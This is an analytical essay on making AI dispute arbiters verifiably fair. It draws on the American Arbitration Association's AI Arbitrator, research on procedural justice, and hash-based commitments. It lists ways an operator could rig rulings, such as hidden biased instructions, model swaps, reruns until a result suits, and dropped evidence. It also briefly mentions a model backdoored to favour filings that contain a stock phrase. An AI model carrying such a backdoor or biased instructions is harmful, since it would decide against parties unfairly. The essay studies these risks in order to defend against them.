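# Designing AI arbiters whose fairness can be checked

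## What a checkable arbiter is and what it guards against

An AI arbiter is an AI system that issues a ruling between parties with opposed interests. A party is any person, firm, or AI agent whose interests the ruling affects. The operator is the organisation that runs the arbiter and could therefore interfere with it. An arbiter is checkable to the extent that the parties can find out for themselves whether it treated them impartially, instead of taking the operator's word for it.

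People have always had reason to question whether a judge is fair. Software can make unfairness harder to detect, because an operator can edit a program in seconds, or run it fifty times on the same case and keep one result, without leaving a trace that a party would see. But software can also make an arbiter easier to check, because anyone who holds the program can fix the version in advance, copy it, and run it again on the same case documents, which nobody can do with a human arbitrator.

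An arbiter is impartial, in the narrow sense used here, if its ruling does not depend on who the parties are, except where the rule it applies says it should. To test this on a case file *x*, we make a second file *x′* by changing the parties' names, reputations and business ties while keeping the contract, the evidence and the arguments the same. The arbiter is impartial in that case if every possible ruling is exactly as probable on *x′* as on *x*. The exception covers laws that treat parties differently depending on who they are. For example, a consumer statute may put the burden of proof on a business, and an arbiter that applies it is still impartial. An impartial arbiter can also rule badly, as it would if it decided cases by coin toss.

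The decision rule is everything that determines how the arbiter decides a case: model weights, instructions, software, settings and the norms it is to apply. It includes much more than the rulebook a party might download. In *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, the American Arbitration Association, whose own system is discussed below, describes some of the parts: engineered prompts, a defined set of documents to which it confines the models, and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Changing any of these can change who wins, even if the published rulebook stays the same.

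### Four technical notions

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, set during training. Two models can share a name and all their software and differ only in their weights, and someone reading a single ruling can't reliably tell which of the two wrote it.

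Hidden instructions are text that the operator places before the parties' documents in the model's input and does not show to the parties. They may be harmless, such as a request to write in numbered paragraphs. But a one-line instruction to treat a signed completion certificate as conclusive could decide hundreds of building disputes.

The software chooses each word by sampling from the model's probabilities. Suppose the model is about to name the winner in its ruling, and gives "firm" a probability of 0.7 and "homeowner" 0.3. The software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "firm" if the number is below 0.7. Real rulings run to pages, and chance enters at every word, but over many runs on the same file the firm still wins some fraction of the time. The draws usually come from a formula whose starting number, the seed, determines all of them. The same rule, file and seed should therefore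 give the same ruling, at least in principle. In symbols, *y = A(R, x, s)*, where *y* is the ruling, *R* the decision rule, *x* the case file and *s* the seed.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file is a one-page letter or the complete weights of a large model, and moving one comma in the letter produces a very different 64 characters. If an operator gives out the hash of its instructions in March and shows someone a file in June, that person can compute the file's hash and compare it with the one from March to check whether the instructions have changed. The hash doesn't show whether the instructions are fair.

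### The homeowner and the building firm

The example throughout is an imaginary dispute. A building firm has replaced a homeowner's roof. The homeowner says it leaks, has sent photographs, and is withholding the last $10,000 of the price. The firm says it finished the job as agreed and wants its money. Their contract sends disputes to an operator whose language model decides them from documents alone, with no hearing or human judge.

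The firm sends this operator 200 cases a year. At $2,500 a claim, which is what the American Arbitration Association charges a claimant to use its AI system, those cases bring in $500,000 in fees. The homeowner will probably never use the operator again. So the operator has a motive to please the firm, and at least six ways to do so.

1. It writes a rule that favours one side. The hidden instructions might tell the model to accept a builder's invoice unless the customer supplies an engineer's report. The operator applies this to every customer alike, so no case stands out from the rest.
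2. It swaps the model or the instructions for one case. The usual rule is fair, and the operator would happily show it to anyone, but this homeowner got a different one.
3. It reruns the case until the result suits. Suppose that the firm has a weak case and would win only one run in five. The chance that it wins at least one of ten independent runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. The operator then issues that run and deletes the others. Every word of the ruling came from the proper model under the proper instructions.
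4. It drops or alters evidence. The photographs of the leak never reach the model, which then applies a fair rule correctly to the wrong file.
5. It rewrites the record. When the homeowner asks what happened to the photographs, the operator produces a log in which they arrived a day after the deadline.
6. It ignores a successful challenge. A reviewer agrees that the model overlooked the photographs, and the operator lets the ruling stand anyway.

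In terms of the formula, the operator can tamper with *R* for everyone, *R* for one person, *s*, or *x*. It can also leave the computation alone but falsify the account of it afterwards, or ignore its correction. A defence against one of these may not work against another. For example, publishing the instructions would expose the invoice rule, but it would not stop the operator from running the case ten times.

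In the first four cases, the homeowner receives much the same fluent, reasoned ruling in the firm's favour. An honest operator would also send such a ruling if the firm deserved to win. A capable language model can write a respectable opinion for either side, so the quality of the reasons is weak evidence that the ruling is fair. Even if the operator means no harm, a routine upgrade in the middle of the homeowner's case affects her in the same way as a deliberate swap and is just as hard for her to detect.

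### Who checks, what they check, and what they assume

Calling an arbiter "verifiable" means little unless we know who can verify it. The homeowner knows her own file better than anyone and has $10,000 at stake, but she sees only one case and may lack technical skill. An auditor can examine secret weights and thousands of cases under a promise of confidentiality, but everyone else must then trust the auditor, whom the operator may be paying. Members of the public, including journalists and researchers, are numerous and independent, but they can work only with what the operator publishes.

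Someone checking an arbiter may examine the rule (are these instructions fair to customers?), its application (did the operator use these instructions, once, on the complete file?) or its effects (how do customers fare over many cases?). A good result on one of these is easy to mistake for a good result on another. Perfect proof that the operator applied its usual instructions doesn't show that the arbiter is fair if those instructions contain the invoice rule. Lawyers and computer scientists use the term "procedural regularity" to mean that every case gets the same rule, fixed before the parties were known, and a thoroughly biased arbiter can meet that standard. Effects can also mislead, because if the firm wins 170 of its 200 cases, the operator may be favouring it, or the firm may go to arbitration only when it is plainly owed the money.

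Finally, every check requires the checker to assume something. When the homeowner compares two hashes, she assumes that the hash function is sound and that the operator ran the file whose hash she holds. Someone who relies on an auditor's report assumes that the auditor was competent and honest and saw the system that decides real cases. Some of these assumptions are safer than others. Finding two different files with the same SHA-256 hash would be a major result in cryptography, but an operator could easily show an auditor a clean copy of the system instead of the one in use. It is therefore more useful to ask how hard the remaining assumptions would be to violate than to ask whether any remain.

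### A real case: the AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit body founded in 1926, administers private dispute resolution in the United States. Its AI Arbitrator decides, or helps to decide, disputes much like the homeowner's. The association announced the system on 17 September 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, 2025) and opened it to cases on 3 November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). *AI Arbitration* (Gorer, 2026) gives the starting date as 2024, but that date may belong to a different tool, an AI search aid for choosing arbitrators that the association released in test form that year (Heep, Alvarez and colleagues, *A Human in the Loop*, 2026).

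At first the AI Arbitrator took only construction disputes with two parties and no live witnesses. The association's February 2026 slides for the United Nations' trade-law commission, *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), still listed commercial cases as a later step. Its current product page, *AI Arbitrator*, offers both construction and commercial cases, still with two parties and on documents alone. The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 percent and resolution 20 to 25 percent faster on that page, but does not give the number of cases behind these figures there or in its announcements. Three weeks before launch, *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* gave the same figure for speed and "35% or greater" for cost, and attributed both to early testing.

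The association developed the system with QuantumBlack, McKinsey's AI arm, and trained it on more than 1,500 of its construction awards (arbitrators' rulings). The procedure follows the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February 2026. Both sides must opt in. If the respondent declines, the case goes to the association's traditional process, provided it already falls under an agreement to arbitrate with the association. The parties file their arguments and evidence in turn, with ten business days for each step. The AI summarises what they filed, and the parties comment on the summaries. The AI then analyses the key issues and drafts an award with brief reasons. A human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and signs the result.

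Because a human issues the ruling, the AI Arbitrator is not quite an AI arbiter in the sense used here. How far from one it is depends on what the human does. The American Arbitration Association tells prospective users that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own", but under rule R-2 of its procedure, users consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the human reviews, revises as needed and finalises. The award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, so the drafting and the review must both fit into that time. Heep and colleagues point out that the arbitrator has access to the full record and so can make an informed decision to depart from the draft. Gorer worries about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it is wrong, and fears that arbitrators will drift from judging cases to validating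 the AI's drafts.

Both could be right, and a party cannot tell which describes its own case, because the parties see neither the AI's analysis of the key issues nor the draft award. An arbitrator who rewrote the whole draft and one who signed it after ten minutes would send them the same kind of document. Courts may face the same difficulty. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, reporting on a Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI, asked how anyone would detect such reliance when the text contains no glaring errors.

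### What a party could test alone

A party can check some of the association's assurances itself. It can read the summary of its submissions and object if the photographs are missing, which partly protects against dropped evidence. It also learns the human arbitrator's name and can look for undisclosed ties to the other side. If the party objects on grounds such as bias, the rules require the association to remove that person. The AI Arbitrator then picks the replacement from the association's roster, as it did the first arbitrator, so the system chooses its own reviewer both times. A party can also check which version of the published rules governs its case, because the version in force on the filing date applies and the association says in *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* that it keeps older versions in an archive.

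The rules fix the procedural text at filing, but not the model's weights or prompts. Rule R-3 also allows the association or the human arbitrator to "review or direct the AI as needed" without requiring either to tell the parties. This power may have good uses, such as repairing a failed summary, but it is also the power an operator would need to swap the model or rerun it. Rule R-6 confines the AI and the human to what the parties submitted. A party can only partly check this, because it can search the final award for outside material but cannot see what else the model received.

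The American Arbitration Association's broader claims about fairness are even harder to test. It lists neutrality and impartiality among its governance principles, and says in its slides that it evaluated the system against completed cases before launch, with "human parity" as the benchmark. The slides give no scores. In the text introducing a video on oversight, also titled *AI Arbitrator*, it says that it evaluates performance to "identify potential bias", and in *How Trust and Transparency Are Shaping Arbitration's Future* that it monitors outcomes against those of experienced human arbitrators. A party that can see only its own case cannot confirm any of this. Even a published score would need careful interpretation, because a system that matches past arbitrators also reproduces any bias they had. If the 1,500 awards favoured contractors, a system that matched them exactly would also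 favour contractors. Gorer raises a similar concern about the training data.

In the American Arbitration Association's defense, its then president, Bridget McCormack, fairly argued that judges and human arbitrators also make decisions whose real reasoning nobody can see, while designers can build AI systems to be auditable and explainable. But even if the operator can audit a system, the parties may not be able to. The association has also made its promise to parties more modest. In October 2025 it promised that they would always know "how the decision is made", but the corresponding sentence on its current page promises that they will know "what the final decision is". This change affects people with few means of investigating for themselves. Smaller companies and parties without lawyers account for nearly 40 percent of the association's commercial and construction cases, according to its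 own figure in *Faster. Better. Smarter*.

The closest thing to an independent test of the AI Arbitrator is the Resolution Simulator, which the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched in March 2026 and sells for another purpose. One party to a construction dispute can use it alone to obtain a simulated decision, and the association says it applies "the same reasoning and analysis" as the AI Arbitrator. A suspicious homeowner could submit her papers twice, once with the firm's real name and once with an invented one, and compare the results. She would need many more runs to learn anything, since two results might differ by chance. She would also have to trust the association that the simulator and the arbitrator use the same weights and instructions on the day her case is decided.

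## Which parts of a fair procedure can be checked

The homeowner could have complete proof that the procedure was fair, showing that the operator used its usual rule, ran it once, and gave it her complete file, and still lose a case she should have won. How much the proof helps her depends on how reliably a good procedure leads to a correct outcome, which varies with the kind of decision.

### Why a faultless procedure can reach a wrong ruling

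In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguishes perfect, imperfect and pure procedural justice. In the perfect kind, we know what a fair outcome would be before we choose a procedure, and some procedure is sure to produce it. For example, several people who want to share a cake equally can agree that whoever cuts it takes the last piece. A cutter who wants as much cake as possible and has a steady hand will cut equal slices, because he can expect to be left with the smallest. In the imperfect kind, we also know what the right outcome would be, but no procedure is sure to produce it. A criminal trial should convict the defendant if and only if he committed the crime, but a court can follow all its rules and still convict an innocent man. In the pure kind, there is no right outcome apart from the procedure. When people freely make a series of fair bets, whatever each of them has at the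 end is fair because the bets were fair.

Guests sharing a cake can check that the slices are equal without checking how it was cut. Gamblers can check only the procedure, and Rawls adds that people must actually have carried it out. A distribution of money doesn't become fair because fair bets could have produced it, so a forged record of a bet is not evidence of fairness, however plausible its figures are. A defendant would like to check both the procedure and the verdict, but the trial is needed because there is no easy way to check the verdict.

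The homeowner is in the defendant's position. Whether her roof leaked is a matter of fact, and an arbiter working from photographs can get it wrong even if no one misbehaves. If a scrupulous arbiter errs in 5 percent of the firm's 200 cases a year, it makes ten wrong rulings, and the records of those cases show no fault in the procedure.

Better models would reduce that number, but some of the errors don't come from the model. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, point out that when the evidence is too weak to settle the facts, a judge must still decide, and does so by applying the burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact remains unproven. If the homeowner bears the burden and her photographs are blurred, the arbiter should follow the rule and decide against her, even though the roof leaks and the decision is therefore wrong about the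 facts. A rule may also fit a case badly. The legal philosopher John Gardner, in *Legal justice and ludic fairness*, quotes Aristotle's remark that laws have to be universal, so they are written for the usual case in the knowledge that they will sometimes be wrong. A clause requiring customers to report defects within 30 days works well for missing tiles but not for a leak that appears only in winter.

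Some steps in an arbitration are matters of pure procedural justice, meaning that any outcome of a fair procedure is fair. If the operator draws a human reviewer by lot from a list of equally qualified people, none of them is the correct choice, and a party can ask only that the draw be fair. The same is true of drawing the random seed. For these steps, proving that the procedure was followed is enough to show that the outcome is fair. It isn't enough for the ruling, which can be wrong about the facts, such as whether a roof leaks, even if the seed was drawn fairly.

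### Eight requirements and what it would take to check them

Rawls's distinction leaves open what makes a procedure fair. In 1980, the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six criteria. A fair procedure treats people alike and stays the same over time (consistency). It keeps out the decision-maker's self-interest and preconceptions (bias suppression) and relies on good information (accuracy). People can get its mistakes reversed (correctability). It reflects the concerns of the groups it affects (representativeness) and respects basic moral standards, which rule out deception and bribery, for example (ethicality).

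Two long-standing legal rules are that nobody may judge their own case and that the judge must hear both sides. They overlap with Leventhal's criteria but are worth listing separately because their requirements are more definite.

| Requirement | What evidence can show one party | What only many cases can show | What calls for judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The operator used the same rule for her as for others | Whether similar cases end alike | Which cases are similar |
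| Bias suppression | Business ties between the operator and the firm | Whether changing the names changes the results | Which differences the rule should allow |
| Accuracy | The photographs reached the model, and the ruling quotes the contract correctly | How often rulings match known answers | Whether the photographs prove a leak |
| Correctability | A reviewer considered her challenge, and the operator obeyed the reviewer | How often challenges succeed, and for whom | Whether the reviewer was right |
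| Representativeness | Whom the operator consulted about the rule | Whether some group fares worse | Whose concerns deserve weight |
| Ethicality | Particular wrongs, such as a false statement to a party | How common such wrongs are | Almost everything else |
| Nobody judges their own cause | Who owns, pays or appoints the arbiter | Whether rulings follow the money | How large a stake disqualifies |
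| Both sides heard | Her filing entered the model's input before the ruling | Whether filings like hers ever change results | Whether the ruling answers her argument |

The rule against judging one's own cause is probably the easiest to check, because it depends on who stands to gain, and nobody has to prove that the gain influenced a ruling. The operator's accounts would show that the firm pays it $500,000 a year. The operator isn't a party to the dispute, so it doesn't break the rule in its strictest form, but the homeowner could reasonably say it comes too close.

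It is hard to check whether an arbiter considered both sides' evidence. A log could show that the photographs entered the model's input, but not whether the model used them. One test is to run the case many times with the photographs and many times without them. If the homeowner wins 60 percent of runs with the photographs and 20 percent without them, they clearly affected the outcome. If the rate is the same, either the model overlooked the photographs or they were irrelevant, and somebody has to read the file to find out which.

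Consistency can mean applying the same rule to everyone or giving similar cases the same result, and the two are easy to confuse. Comparing hashes can show that two customers got the same rule. Whether two customers with leaking roofs should have got the same result depends on factors such as the age of the roofs, the weather and the wording of the contracts. Statistics can help only after someone has decided which of these differences matter. Bias is also hard to see in a single ruling, so researchers measure it over many paired files.

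Records help least with representativeness and ethicality. They might show that the operator consulted three builders' associations and no consumer group before writing its instructions. A builder and a homeowner could agree on that fact and still disagree about whether it made the procedure unfair.

### Control over the process, and why losers accept rulings

Psychologists have also studied fair procedure by asking people what they consider fair. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began this work in the 1970s. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) reviews it and three decades of later research.

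Thibaut and Walker distinguished two kinds of control. Process control is the parties' influence over which evidence and arguments get presented, and decision control is their influence over the result. People who bargain keep both. With a mediator they give up some process control but can still refuse a settlement. In an adversarial court they present their own cases and a judge decides, while an inquisitor both investigates and decides. Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students, leaving out words like "judge" and "lawyer", and asked which was fairest for imaginary conflicts. A strong majority chose the adversarial one. Later studies found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, whereas people in Asian countries tended to split between adversarial procedure and mediation.

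Parties keep much of this process control under a documents-only arbiter because they choose what to file. They lose some of it if the model works from a summary instead of the filings, so it matters that the American Arbitration Association lets parties comment on its AI's summaries.

The experiments also examined how the procedures affected the evidence. *Procedural Justice*, Diamond and Zeisel's review of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, describes the experiments as comparing actual and perceived justice. According to MacCoun, when each side's representative gathered the facts, the result was a more biased selection of the available facts than when a neutral third party gathered them. So the procedure that people thought fairest gave the decision-maker a more distorted picture. An operator that designed its arbiter purely to please the parties might make it less accurate.

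Thibaut and Walker thought that people want process control because it improves their chances. The psychologists Tom Tyler and Allan Lind argued that people also see their treatment as a sign of their standing in the community, so even when they lose, they care whether the authority is neutral, trustworthy and respectful. Tyler surveyed the same Chicago residents twice, asking how fair they thought the police and courts were and whether they obeyed the law. Earlier views of fairness predicted later obedience better than earlier obedience predicted later views of fairness, which suggests that people's views of fairness had at least some effect on whether they obeyed the law.

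In a later California survey, Tyler and Yuen Huo asked people whether they had accepted the outcome of an encounter with police or courts. They measured each influence on acceptance with a standardised coefficient, which is roughly how many standard deviations acceptance changes when the influence changes by one standard deviation. The coefficient was 0.46 for trust in the authority's motives, 0.32 for fair treatment and only 0.09 for the fairness of the outcome. For actual compliance, the coefficients were smaller, at 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07 respectively.

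Arbitration also offers some evidence about behaviour. Lind and colleagues studied litigants whom federal courts in nine American states had sent to compulsory arbitration. The arbitration was non-binding, so litigants could reject the award. Their sense that the procedure was fair predicted acceptance more strongly than the size of the award did (0.47 against 0.20). In New Jersey, a similar programme for car accidents cut private settlements from 92 to 45 percent of cases, because people who would otherwise have settled took a hearing instead. They rated telling their side as more important than winning or saving money.

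Most of these field studies are correlational, so they can't rule out that people who already respect an institution judge its procedures more kindly. MacCoun thinks the influence almost surely runs both ways. Laboratory experiments support the claim that procedure affects acceptance, and the homeowner may well accept losing more readily if she feels the arbiter listened.

### How people rate AI judges

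*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether people think a machine can give them a fair hearing. In September 2020, the researchers recruited 1,710 Americans, who each read one story about a man called John Smith. Depending on the story, he wanted bail, a lighter sentence or a refund for a $2,500 camera, and he always lost. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

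The algorithm scored 0.466 points lower than the human on average. A hearing added 0.297 points and understandable reasoning 0.305. In March 2021, a second experiment with 5,086 participants, using only the bail story, found a larger gap of 0.578 and gains of 0.287 and 0.295. The two gains add up to 0.582, almost exactly the size of the gap, and participants rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither. The gains were about as large for algorithms as for humans.

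The refund story, the closest to the homeowner's dispute, received the lowest ratings whether a human or an algorithm decided. Its human arbitrator averaged about 3.6, lower than the average of about 4.2 for the algorithm deciding bail. Chen and colleagues warn that several things could explain this. One possibility is that people distrust private arbitration more than they distrust machines.

They also estimated how much of the gap came from particular beliefs about the decision-maker. Lower expectations of accuracy accounted for 29.3 percent and lower expectations of thoroughness for 27.3 percent. Doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John accounted for 12 percent, and doubts about whether he had a chance to speak for only 2 percent. These estimates assume that no unmeasured attitude affected both the beliefs and the ratings, which nobody can verify. If they are roughly right,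 they are encouraging for checkable arbiters. The stories described both the human and the algorithm as highly accurate, so participants who thought the algorithm less accurate did not believe what they were told, and good evidence of accuracy might change their minds.

In *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024, published in a journal in 2026), Henning and Langenbach showed 4,250 Germans official decisions about moving a refugee, allocating a daycare place and admitting a student. Participants saw either no reasons, an empty statement that the decision followed the applicable regulations, a general rule, an explanation of how the rule applied to the person, or an explanation of what would have changed the result. Reasons specific to the person raised ratings for both humans and machines, but more for machines, and sometimes effectively closed the gap. The experimenters wrote these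 reasons, so the study measures how people respond to them, not whether a real system's reasons would be true. However, a party could test a statement of what would have changed the result. If the arbiter tells the homeowner that an engineer's report would have won her the case, someone can add a report to the file and run the arbiter again.

Adding a human reviewer has an even stronger effect on fairness ratings. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 7,651 participants, on sentencing, bail and arbitration cases. The experiments compared decisions by a human, by an algorithm, and by a human who consulted an algorithm's recommendation. Even minimal human review eliminated the gap in ratings between human and algorithmic decisions overall, but it only narrowed the gap among Black liberals. The Amsterdam Center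 for Law and Economics (ACLE, 2025) had announced an earlier version of this work, with more than 4,800 observations, in which a brief review closed the gap completely. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found much the same in a small experiment, whose 264 participants rated AI judges as less fair than human judges but mixed decisions as about as fair as human ones.

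People do sometimes care how much the human does. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found that machine predictions with *high* human involvement scored best. Perhaps the reviewer's title matters more in a courtroom. Either way, the 2026 result is a reason not to take good ratings as proof of good oversight. Chen and colleagues call the danger "human-washing", meaning that token review makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The parties to an AI Arbitrator case would have difficulty noticing it because they never see the draft.

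### Feeling fairly treated by an unfair procedure

If people care so much about being heard, an authority can easily give them a hearing and still keep the result it wanted. This objection to relying on perceived fairness predates AI judges. MacCoun discusses it under the Marxist term "false consciousness", and describes an experiment by Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley that comes close to demonstrating the problem. An experimenter set students' workload for a task. Some students got no say. Others gave their opinion on a tentative workload, which the experimenter then reduced. He told the rest that his decision was final, invited their comments anyway, listened, and repeated the decision. These students still rated the procedure as fairer than did those who got no say, and felt that they had more control, even though their comments could not change the decision.

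MacCoun also describes a settlement conference in which the lawyers had agreed on terms, but one of them feared his client would insist on her day in court. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement. The terms may have been good, but her story had no influence on them.

The students' feeling of fairness survived being told plainly that their opinions would change nothing, so The Nation (2026) seems too optimistic in objecting that any such feeling produced by robot judges "does not survive its first contact with reality." Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014), in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice*, found that having a say makes people think they will get what they want, which would help explain why a hearing that cannot change the outcome still feels fair. An arbiter with access to a language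 model could hold many such hearings, asking patient questions and writing a courteous paragraph on every point the homeowner raised. Chen and colleagues (2022) acknowledged the risk, imagining long hearings that never affect the outcome and soothing explanations that are untrue.

Defenders of this research can reply that the researchers never claimed to certify procedures. In *Justice Sotomayor and the Jurisprudence of Procedural Justice*, Tyler and Tracey Meares state that they are concerned with people's judgements of fairness, not objective features of the legal system. Those judgements do respond to the procedure, since students who gave their opinions before the final decision gave higher ratings than students who spoke after it. Complaints may also alert an operator to a fault that its logs don't record. So satisfaction is worth measuring, but it can't replace evidence of what the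 operator and the arbiter did.

MacCoun suggests that researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure with what happened in it, without deciding which outcomes are just. An operator might ask 500 losing parties whether the arbiter considered their evidence, then check its logs to see whether the evidence reached the model, and rerun the cases without that evidence to see whether it made any difference. We would learn much more from the share of satisfied parties who turned out to be mistaken than from an average satisfaction score.

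Evidence of conduct might also make parties harder to placate. In laboratory studies that MacCoun reviews, having a say affected people's judgements less when they already knew whether the authority was trustworthy. People seemed to use how they were treated as a clue to trustworthiness they couldn't observe. A homeowner who could see what the operator did with her photographs would need such clues less.

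But she would have to check, or have someone check for her. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, ratings rose by about 0.3 points when the story mentioned that anyone could retrace the decision-maker's reasoning, even though no participant did so. A published hash might well raise ratings in the same way even if nobody ever compares it with a file.

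## Open rules and rules fixed in advance

Comparing a file with a published hash is useful to the homeowner only if the file contains the whole decision rule and the operator published the hash early enough. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) discusses what "whole" and "early enough" should mean for software that grants visas or selects tax returns for audit. Most of that discussion also applies to an AI arbiter, though a language model and a regular customer each create problems that a visa lottery doesn't.

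### Four properties of a regular procedure

Kroll and colleagues start from procedural regularity, which they trace to the American law of due process. In *Marchant v. Pennsylvania Railroad* (1894), the Supreme Court held that a woman had received due process because general laws, and not laws made to affect her individually, had determined her rights. Software should meet the same standard, they argue, and they break it down into four properties that a designer can build in:

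1. The operator used the same rule for every decision.
2. The operator fully specified the rule, and reliably recorded it, before it knew whom the rule would affect.
3. The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
4. If a decision needs random inputs, no interested party controls them.

Due process binds governments, so a private operator owes the homeowner these things only if a contract or a statute says so.

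An operator can truthfully say that it used the same model for two customers even if it gave the model different instructions for each, and so applied different rules. It may not even know whether the model was the same. Many companies rent a language model from an AI developer and access it over the internet. These companies don't have the weights, so they can't hash them and must rely on the developer's assurance that the weights didn't change between decisions.

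Recording the rule before the parties are known protects the homeowner well against a rule aimed at her personally, because the operator had never heard of her. It gives her little protection against a rule aimed at the building firm's customers in general. The operator has known the firm for years and knows its usual dispute, in which the customer holds back the last instalment and has photographs but no engineer's report. The invoice rule requires such a report but names nobody, so the operator can record it long before this customer's roof leaks. Kroll and colleagues warn that a tax rule could single out one filer through a combination of postal code, gender and birth month. The operator doesn't need to be nearly that precise, because the firm is on the same side of all its cases.

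Who picks the random seed, and whether the same seed gives the same ruling each time, mostly determine whether anyone can reproduce a ruling and whether the operator can use randomness to steer it.

### Why publishing the rule is not enough

Kroll and colleagues give four reasons why publishing a program's source code, and even its inputs and outputs, often isn't enough to show that the procedure was regular.

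Some things have to stay secret. If a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, cheats would stop showing them. Businesses have trade secrets, and case files contain private information. People could game a language model much more thoroughly than they can game a tax authority. If the operator published the model's weights and instructions, the firm could run its own copy of the arbiter, feed it a draft claim, and reword the draft until it won nine runs out of ten. The homeowner could do the same in theory, but the firm can spread the cost over 200 cases a year and she has only one.

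Still, the case for secrecy is weaker for an arbiter than for a tax authority. A tax authority is looking for people who hide things, whereas a homeowner who learns that the arbiter gives weight to engineers' reports and pays for one has improved the evidence. She also can't argue her case properly without knowing which norms apply. So it seems right to publish the norms in plain words and keep secret, if anything, only the weights and the exact wording of the instructions.

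Another reason is that people often can't tell what software will do by reading its code, unless its designers built it for review. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users. It came from a common programming error in code that anyone could read, yet it went unnoticed for two years. Reading the source code is even less useful with machine learning, because the code shows how the system learns, not the rule it ended up with. In a language model, that rule is spread over several billion weights, and nobody can read through them to find where a signed completion certificate outweighs a photograph of a leak.

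A tester learns more by running the program, but only about the inputs she tries. Kroll and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless every program has that property or none does. The theorem doesn't apply to a language model with a maximum input length, because a tester could in principle try every possible input. But if a case file runs to 10,000 word-pieces and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 of them, the number of possible files is 1 followed by 50,000 zeros.

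So many untested inputs leave plenty of room to hide something. Kroll and colleagues describe an annual contest in which programmers write code that looks innocent to other programmers but secretly misbehaves. They also mention a back door in Juniper's security equipment that lasted for years despite expert review. An operator could train its model to favour any filing that contains a stock phrase from the firm's letterhead, and someone reading the published weights would find no suspicious line of code.

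Published weights are still useful because journalists could run thousands of invented disputes through the model, swapping the parties' names, without asking the operator's permission. But the homeowner couldn't predict the outcome of her case from the weights alone. To estimate her chance of winning, she would have to run her case through the model many times with the right instructions and settings.

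If an arbiter uses randomness, its published code also can't show whether the operator ran the homeowner's case once or reran it until the firm won, because the code could have produced that result either way.

Finally, engineers regularly alter search engines and spam filters, and some systems update themselves after every decision, so a published rule is out of date before anyone has studied it. A language model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, but the rest of the decision rule is easier to change. If the operator adds each finished ruling to the documents that its software searches for relevant passages, the arbiter decides the firm's 150th case under a slightly different rule from its 149th, even though nobody meant to change the rule.

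Even if a program is simple, fixed and uses no random numbers, publishing it also doesn't rule out that the operator swapped the instructions for the homeowner's case. In a shorter essay with the same title, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) observe that it is "very hard to tell which software is actually running" in a particular instance.

### How a commitment works

A commitment is a published value that binds its maker to a hidden file, which the maker can reveal later for others to check. Kroll and colleagues compare it to a document in a sealed envelope that a third party keeps. Unlike the envelope, a commitment doesn't need anyone to guard it, and anyone can copy it.

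To commit to a file *m*, the operator draws a random number *r* and computes *c* = Com(*m*, *r*), where Com is a public formula. It publishes *c* and keeps *m* and *r* secret. To open the commitment, it reveals *m* and *r*. Anyone can then compute Com(*m*, *r*) and check whether it equals *c*. The scheme is secure if it has two properties.

**Hiding** means that *c* reveals nothing about *m*. In the exact definition, a suspicious reader chooses two files, *m*₀ and *m*₁. The operator picks one by tossing a fair coin, commits to it, and shows the reader *c*. The reader then guesses which file it was. The scheme is hiding if no reader with a feasible amount of computing power can guess correctly with probability noticeably above one half. It is perfectly hiding if even a reader with unlimited computing power guesses correctly with probability exactly one half.

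**Binding** means that the operator can't commit to one file and later reveal a different one. The scheme is binding if no operator with feasible computing power can find two different files *m* and *m′*, with numbers *r* and *r′*, such that Com(*m*, *r*) = Com(*m′*, *r′*). It is perfectly binding if no such pair exists.

The usual way to build a commitment is with a hash function *H*:

*c* = *H*(*r*, *m*)

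Here *r* is a random string of 256 bits. If the operator left it out and published *H*(*m*), a reader could test guesses about the instructions. For example, if she suspected that they were a known standard text, either with or without the invoice rule, she could hash both versions and see which one matched. With *r* included, she would also have to guess *r*, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 10⁷⁷. At 10²⁰ guesses a second, trying them all would take about 10⁵⁷ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

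The commitment is binding because an operator that could open *c* to two different files would have found two inputs with the same hash, which a hash is designed to make infeasible. This requires *r* to have a fixed length. Otherwise the operator could pass off the first sentence of its instructions, *m*, as part of the random number *r* and open the commitment to a shorter text.

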